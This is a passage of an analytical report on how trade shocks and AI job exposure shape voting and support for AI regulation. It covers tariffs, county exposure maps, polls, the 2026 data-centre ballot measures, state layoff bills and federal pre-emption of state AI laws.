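A second explanation concerns status and identity. In a model by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini, people can identify mainly with their class or mainly with their nation. Those who identify with their class want higher taxes on the rich and better benefits. If a shock from abroad makes nationality feel more important, they ask for protection from foreigners and care less about redistribution. This would explain why, in Europe, exposure to Chinese imports did not increase votes for left-wing parties that opposed free trade, even though those parties offered both protection and benefits.

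Hays, Lim and Spoon (2019) tested this explanation in Europe and found that import shocks raised support for far-right parties through hostility to immigrants. They found no evidence that worries about the economy played a part. Ballard-Rosa, Rickard and Scheve (2021) report a similar link in Britain in *Local economic shocks from globalisation are linked to an increase in authoritarian values*. One weakness of this kind of evidence is that some people take their opinions on immigration from a party they already support.

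The number of immigrants seems to matter less than how people feel about them. Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, found that support for Leave was no higher in regions with more immigrants or more recent arrivals, although the campaign was largely about immigration. In the United States, immigrants moved into exposed commuting zones, and Equitable Growth suggests that this may have fed divisive politics among factory workers who had stayed and grown older there. But the large inflows came after 2010, and exposed counties had already shifted towards the Republicans by 2008, so they cannot have started the shift.

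A third explanation is distrust of governments that offered little help. After the Second World War, Western governments combined freer trade with welfare states that were supposed to share the gains, an arrangement known as embedded liberalism. Colantone and Stanig argue that as companies became able to move more easily to low-tax countries, governments were less able to pay for this compensation and their promise to provide it became less believable. Voters who no longer expected compensation asked for protection instead. The American record fits this explanation, since Trade Adjustment Assistance reached only a small share of the workers who lost their jobs to imports.

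Distrust has less direct support than the other explanations, because the main studies infer it from how people voted. The best evidence for it comes from shocks other than Chinese imports. After the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994, less educated voters in regions that competed with Mexico turned away from the Democrats, apparently because they felt abandoned. In Western Europe, regions with many public-sector jobs, which were most exposed to budget cuts, voted more for left-wing parties opposed to globalisation after 2008. Other studies found that the cuts also helped the nationalist right.

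### Does compensation soften the reaction?

A few studies suggest that government help reduces the political backlash to trade shocks. Colantone and colleagues cite work by Yotam Margalit on American elections and by Stephanie Rickard, which found that such help reduced the vote against incumbents and against globalisation. Earlier research found less opposition to trade in rich countries with more generous public spending. But governments decide where the money goes, so places that got more help may have differed in other ways from places that got less.

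Cash may also be the wrong kind of help for a region that has lost its main industry. Colantone and colleagues think compensating such places would have required rebuilding their economies, which is much harder than paying unemployment benefits. Colantone and Stanig blame the Brexit result partly on the lack of effective compensation, but they did not test this interpretation.

### Tariffs that won votes without adding jobs

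Donald Trump offered exposed regions tariffs. Between 2018 and 2019, the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3.1% to 21%, and China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8% to 21.8%. The government also paid farmers more than $23 billion to make up for lost exports. Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Help for the Heartland?*, followed jobs in 722 commuting zones until 2023 and votes until 2024. They measure how much protection an industry received as

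protection = 100 × d × Σ_k (m_k × Δt_k)

where d is the share of the industry's output that it sells in the United States, m_k is the share of American spending on its products that goes to imports from country k, and Δt_k is the change in the logarithm of one plus the tariff on those imports. Suppose an industry sells 80% of its output at home, Chinese imports take 20% of the market, and the tariff on them rises from 3% to 25%. Its protection is 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.19, or about 3.1. If the industry provides 2% of a zone's jobs, it adds 0.06 to the zone's exposure, which is close to the national average in 2019.

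The table shows the estimated effects at average exposure, in percentage points.

| Policy | Employment-to-population ratio, 2018–2023 | Share identifying as Republican, 2018–2023 | Trump's two-party vote share, 2020 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American import tariffs | +0.07 | +0.97 | +0.81 |
| Foreign retaliation | −0.01 | −0.66 | −0.07 |
| Farm subsidies | +0.003 | +0.003 | +0.04 |
| Combined | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.78 |

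Import tariffs had no statistically detectable effect on employment, and the margin of error rules out an average gain of more than about 0.2 points. The China shock had lowered employment in the average zone by about 1.5 points. Protected industries sold more, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices, and they raised spending on machinery considerably more than payroll. Incomes in protected zones rose slightly in the first two years, and most of the gain went to business owners.

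The effect on votes is clearer but also imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 1.5 points. Two earlier studies found that foreign retaliation hurt Republicans substantially in the 2018 midterms. One of them finds a weaker effect when it includes the 2019 tariffs and uses more detailed industry categories, as Autor and colleagues do.

Autor and colleagues calculate that without the tariffs, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024. They calculate that he would still have won the election, but by only about 4,000 votes in Pennsylvania. Like the calculation for 2016, this treats a relative effect as a national one, so it would leave out any votes Trump lost across the country because of higher prices.

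### Why voters rewarded the tariffs

Autor and colleagues found little sign that voters believed the tariffs were working, because people in protected zones were no more likely than others to say that their household income had risen. In a national poll in August 2019, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60% agreed that American consumers paid for them and 37% said they hurt the United States more than China. Autor and colleagues conclude that many voters were rewarding Trump for confronting China. But the income answers don't rule out a belief that the tariffs were working, since a worker whose pay had not risen could still believe that tariffs had saved the local plant or would bring jobs later.

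They also argue that this reaction was strongest where Chinese imports had done the most damage. The predicted gain for Trump was 1.07 points in zones with above-median exposure to the China shock and 0.46 points elsewhere. But the more exposed zones also had more than twice as much tariff protection, which is almost the same ratio as between the gains. The larger gain may therefore reflect more protection rather than a stronger reaction to each unit of it.

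If voters reward a policy for the stand it takes, politicians have little reason to drop it when it fails to create jobs. The tariffs changed little under President Biden, and Trump raised them again after returning to office in 2025. Such a policy can also take the place of better ones, because a government that has already won credit in a region has less need to spend money helping workers there.

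The farm payments show that voters can reward practical help as well. Zones that received larger payments gained jobs and moved towards Trump. The average effects in the table are tiny because most Americans live in places that received very little. Unlike retraining, the payments arrived within months of the damage and did not require recipients to change jobs or go back to school.

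## Regional exposure and support for regulating AI

The China shock changed who held seats in Congress partly because it moved votes in competitive districts. AI exposure is highest in big cities that already vote heavily for Democrats, where a similar shift in votes might change few results. Whether regional job losses make regulation more likely also depends on what people blame for them and what policies they ask for. AI governance ranges from safety rules for AI developers to help for displaced workers, and voters who want one of these policies may not care about the others.

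### Where exposed workers vote

Muro and colleagues mapped AI exposure by county using data on what people ask Claude to do. They found that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and that those 62 hold 75% of the 100 counties' population. Most American counties voted Republican that year, so 100 counties picked at random would have included far fewer Democratic ones.

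AI exposure doesn't necessarily make people vote Democratic. Muro and colleagues attribute the link between the two to where people in exposed occupations work. Programmers, analysts and marketers work mostly in big cities, which already favoured Democrats for other reasons, such as education levels. They also cite research by Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis, who found that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to use AI and to hold exposed jobs.

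Some of the exposed states are politically competitive. Arizona and Georgia, which Trump won in 2024, are among the 15 most exposed states. Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin are in the middle, and Nevada ranks last. But the differences between states are modest, so even a candidate in Nevada has many exposed voters.

*A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects this map to New York's Democratic primaries of 23 June 2026. Candidates backed by Mamdani, the city's democratic socialist mayor, beat incumbents in several congressional districts. Manhattan is one of the most exposed counties in the country, and Lichtenberg argues that its office workers are voting out of frustration with a party that has responded to their worries by talking about retraining.

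The timing is suggestive, but one exposed city voting for the left is weak evidence. New Yorkers in exposed jobs probably also differ from other voters in age, schooling and rent, any of which could explain their choice. A proper test would compare how Mamdani's candidates did in neighbourhoods with more exposed workers and in otherwise similar neighbourhoods with fewer. Lichtenberg makes no such comparison and acknowledges that the causes are in dispute.

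### Job fears and policy views

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 65% of people surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. By June and July the figures were 68% overall, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, though the overall rise is within the margin of error. Among people with jobs, 41% worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

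Job worries don't seem to be the main reason for wanting regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) breaks down first-round answers by age. The middle column leaves out people who don't work.

| Age | Workers worried about losing a job or hours to AI | Adults who say government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 57% |
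| 50–64 | 40% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 73% |

Age groups that worried more about work were less likely to want more regulation. These groups are small and differ in other ways, and the pattern reverses between parties, where Democrats worried more and wanted more regulation. Still, people over 65 were the most in favor of regulation, and few of them have jobs. In the summer round, more people expected AI to harm privacy (69%) and children's safety online (61%) than jobs (58%).

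TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* cites Quinnipiac polls in which the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

Experiments can separate the effect of fear about jobs from the effects of age and party. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, chosen at random, from a fictitious politician. The others formed a control group, in which 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points.

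All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The clearest difference was in support for a robot tax, which was higher among readers of the pessimistic statement than among readers of the optimistic one.

The statements did not get people to act either. About 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% did, and reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have been slow to campaign on AI. Their survey predates the fights over data centres, which have since mobilised many people.

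A threat to someone's own job may affect their policy views more than a general warning. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. If real layoffs have the same effect, displaced office workers may ask for limits on AI before they ask for better benefits.

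Such answers may not predict votes. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that asking people to imagine losing their job to AI heavily shapes what they say. It also notes that Andrew Yang made unemployment from technology the centre of his 2020 presidential campaign and failed to win broad support. Other research it reviews finds that workers still blame trade and immigration for their insecurity more than they blame machines.

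Antoniades and colleagues study county votes in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Their shift-share measure combines each county's mix of occupations with the jump in demand for AI-related work after ChatGPT's release. A one standard deviation rise in AI vacancies per unemployed person increased the Democratic share by 3.4 points. They attribute this to moderate voters rewarding the party in the White House for a strong local job market, and to the new jobs attracting graduates, who lean Democratic.

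An effect of 3.4 points is surprisingly large for a rise of only about 0.1% in the share of vacancies that involve AI. By comparison, Chinese imports opened a gap of about 1 point between more and less exposed counties. Places that hire AI specialists may have resisted the national swing to Trump for reasons that the study's controls miss. The study also measures AI hiring rather than displacement. If voters reward a president for AI jobs, they would presumably punish a president of either party for AI layoffs.

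Workers exposed to AI may not see themselves as losing from it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of Western Europe, found that people in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. By contrast, workers vulnerable to robots had moved towards the radical right. Well-paid office workers may expect AI to raise their income, in which case their views could change quickly if they started losing their jobs to it.

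### Data centres and the 2026 ballots

Opponents of AI have had the most success against data centres, which are being built in different places from where workers exposed to AI live. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports that construction has been mainly in rural states, including Arizona, Georgia and Nevada. Nevada has the lowest AI exposure of any state on the Brookings map.

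On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and took the side of limits in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists them:

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 |
| Approved other limits, or a statement of opposition | 7 |
| Rejected a measure favourable to data centres | 13 |
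| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, Illinois 7, Maine 4 and Kansas 3. There were none in Massachusetts, Virginia, Maryland, Washington or Colorado, the five states where Digital Planet projects the largest share of jobs lost to AI. This distribution partly reflects which places let residents force a vote. The figure of 40 out of 41 overstates how united people were, since nine of the measures were non-binding and people tend to organise a vote where opposition is already strong.

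One of the votes was in Janesville, Wisconsin, which lost its General Motors assembly plant in 2008. A developer wants to build a data centre on the site. Residents voted to require their approval if the project costs more than $450 million, though a former factory town might once have welcomed almost any large investment.

National polls also show wide opposition. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed building data centres in their community. In the Pennsylvania surveys, opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% to 61% in four months, with increases among both Democrats (from 57% to 69%) and Republicans (from 39% to 54%). A Gallup poll in March had put opposition at 71%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pennsylvania survey probably found less opposition at that time because 30% of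 its respondents were neutral.

People oppose data centers mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI taking jobs. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds water use and doubts about how many jobs the buildings create, and notes that these worries cross party lines. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes candidates in both parties backing away from projects their own leaders had courted. In Michigan, the Republican Senate candidate called for a one-year moratorium.

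Accounts differ on how much AI mattered in the midterm elections. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centres helped Democrats win key races, while well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, in which AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

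Both accounts could be right. An issue that decides 1% of votes can settle a very close race, but it is unlikely to explain why Congress changed hands. The same poll asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many voters would therefore welcome AI regulation, but few would abandon a politician who ignored the issue.

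A local ban on data centres does little to protect local workers from being replaced by AI. If a town in Ohio bans data centres, an insurance company there can still replace its staff with software that runs on computers in Texas. Bans would slow job losses only if they spread far enough to make computing scarce or expensive. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) describes a scenario by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public scepticism slow the use of AI enough to keep its effects on work manageable. In the same article, a J.P. Morgan strategist says that efforts before the election to slow construction had been temporary or had struggled to advance.

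### What state laws do

Digital Planet found that the states most at risk of losing jobs to AI pass or propose about four times as many AI laws as the states least at risk. Fear of job losses may not explain the difference. According to an appendix, the count covers three types of bill: rules on how state agencies use AI, rules on automated decisions (especially in benefit programmes), and bills creating a chief AI officer or similar post. None of these stops a private employer from replacing workers. The most exposed states also tend to have large governments and large technology industries, so they might pass more of these laws even if no one there feared for their job. Washington, D.C., which isn't a state, has the highest projected losses but no major AI law.

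The clerks least able to cope with a layoff are often in state capitals, where the government is a major employer. Rules on how state agencies use AI may therefore matter more to these workers than they seem to. For example, a law requiring human review of benefit decisions could preserve some office jobs in Springfield, even if legislators passed it only to make decisions fairer.

Bills aimed directly at layoffs have made less progress. The table gives their status in August 2026, based on MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*.

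| State | What the bill would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Study AI's effect on the workforce and ways to track AI layoffs | Enacted |
| New York | Make employers that are publicly traded or have more than 100 staff report yearly on how AI affects hiring | Awaiting the governor's signature |
| New Jersey | Require 90 days' notice of AI layoffs, add 26 weeks of unemployment benefits and give tax credits to firms that keep their staff | Proposed |
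| California, Illinois, Pennsylvania | Make employers disclose when AI is behind a mass layoff | Under consideration |
| Minnesota | Require the same disclosure, plus 90 days of continued wages and access to retraining | Under consideration |
| New York, Mississippi | Tax employers that replace workers with AI | Little progress |

A state's exposure to AI does not predict well whether its legislators will propose these bills. Mississippi is one of the least exposed states, yet its legislators proposed a tax of up to $10,000 for every job that AI displaced.

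The bills would also change what employers say about layoffs. Companies now have some reason to blame AI, because it makes job cuts look like progress to investors. Through October 2026, employers had cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts, about a fifth of the year's total, Cameron reports, citing the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Under the New Jersey bill, an employer that laid off 200 people because of AI and gave no notice could owe $3,000 for each worker, or $600,000. The same employer would avoid that penalty by blaming weak sales, so the number of layoffs attributed to AI could fall even if no jobs were saved. Workers would have the opposite incentive, since blaming AI would double their benefits, and the state would have to decide who was right. Investigators for Trade Adjustment Assistance found such decisions hard even with import data.

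Safety laws have advanced further than layoff bills. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws are meant to prevent disasters and do not stop developers from selling software that replaces workers such as claims clerks.

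So anger about AI could lead to four quite different results:

| Response | Example | Effect on a displaced office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Job protection | Notice periods, taxes on replacing workers | May delay or prevent the layoff |
| Aid | Extra unemployment benefits | Replaces some income after the layoff |
| Building bans | Ohio's local measures | Almost none, unless bans become widespread |
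| Safety law | SB 53 in California | None directly |

### Concentrated losses or a broad coalition

People who lose a lot in the same place are easier to organise than people who each lose a little in different places. Ten thousand workers laid off in one city share a mayor, local newspapers and a member of Congress, who will probably hear about the layoffs often. If the same layoffs are spread across a hundred cities, each city has only a hundred laid-off workers. *AI and cosmopolitanism* (Balcázar, Becher and Stegmuller, 2024) cites earlier work by Balcázar in which AI increases collective action and conflict between workers and firms, mainly because workers fear that it will make their skills less valuable. The paper contrasts this with research in which AI creates no clear division between winners and losers, and instead raises support for redistribution and loyalty to one's own group.

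Exposed cities may have little electoral leverage if they already vote heavily Democratic. If fear of AI moves one voter in a hundred to the Democrats, a candidate who would have won with 75% of the vote wins with 76%, while the same shift could decide a close race elsewhere. But politicians in safe seats do respond to local losses. Import competition made even members of Congress from safe districts more protectionist. These politicians can also lose primaries, as incumbents in New York did to Mamdani's candidates. Pressure from exposed cities may therefore change what Democrats propose more than how many seats they win.

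A simple model shows when geographic concentration of job losses helps a bill for displaced workers pass the House of Representatives. Suppose members support the bill only if their own district has lost at least 5% of its jobs to AI. A majority then requires losses of that size in at least 218 of the 435 districts.

| National job loss | Spread evenly | 20% in some districts, none elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
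| 4% | 0 votes | 87 votes |
| 6% | 435 votes | 130 votes |

When national job losses are small, only concentrated losses produce any votes for regulation. Eighty-seven members can't pass a bill alone, but they can trade their support on other issues for votes on this one. When national losses are larger, they easily produce a majority if they are evenly spread, but not if they are concentrated. The 5% threshold is invented, and real members also follow their party and the national news, but any threshold gives a similar pattern. Since AI exposure is fairly even across the country, the model suggests that Congress might feel little pressure for some time and then a great deal within a few years.

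Which jobs are at risk also affects the size of a coalition for regulating AI. If clerks lose their jobs before programmers do, legislators from both parties will have displaced workers among their constituents, because clerical work is spread across Republican and Democratic states. That would fit public opinion, which has not yet divided along party lines on the issue. In the Pennsylvania survey, 24% said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the highest share for any of the eight issues covered. Bove cites an NBC News poll in which 20% trusted Republicans more on AI and 19% trusted Democrats more.

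Much of the harm so far has fallen on young people whom employers did not hire. They share no former workplace or union, and many may not know that AI played a part. Others may blame foreigners, as many voters did when robots replaced factory workers. A bill in Congress against foreign call centres would not help an American agent replaced by software.

### Federal pre-emption

Exposed cities have more influence over their own state governments than over Congress. Massachusetts voters, for example, rarely decide who becomes president, but they elect the legislature that could regulate AI in their state. The federal government has been trying to limit states' power to regulate AI. With an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to contest state AI laws, and he threatened to cut off federal money, including broadband funds, to states that pass them.

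The state laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since that order, arguing that no president or agency has the authority to do so. Even if EPIC is right, the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding could deter states with small budgets from regulating AI.

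Congress has clearer authority to override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft combines federal rules with a three-year block on state rules, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Both sponsors come from states with high AI exposure, so representing exposed workers does not necessarily make a politician defend state laws. Voters do not seem attached to state laws either. In the Pennsylvania survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI, and 15% wanted the states to.

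Trust in federal regulators is separate from support for regulating AI. Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). This may reflect who is president, in which case it could reverse after the next election.

In September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that Congress had dozens of AI bills to choose from. That month, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected slow progress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026),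 an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto threat to favour lighter regulation. One plausible bargain is modest national rules in return for limits on state laws.

States may regulate AI before the federal government does. Democrats will hold at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, their first majority in 16 years, according to Bonatesta. They gained both chambers in Arizona, one of the 15 most exposed states.

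A federal block would most obviously threaten state safety rules and limits on how companies use AI. Notice periods for AI layoffs are partly employment law, so whether the block covered them would depend on its wording. Extra unemployment benefits would probably still be allowed, since paying them does not regulate AI. But states would have to pay for them on their own, and those that lost the most jobs would also be losing tax revenue.
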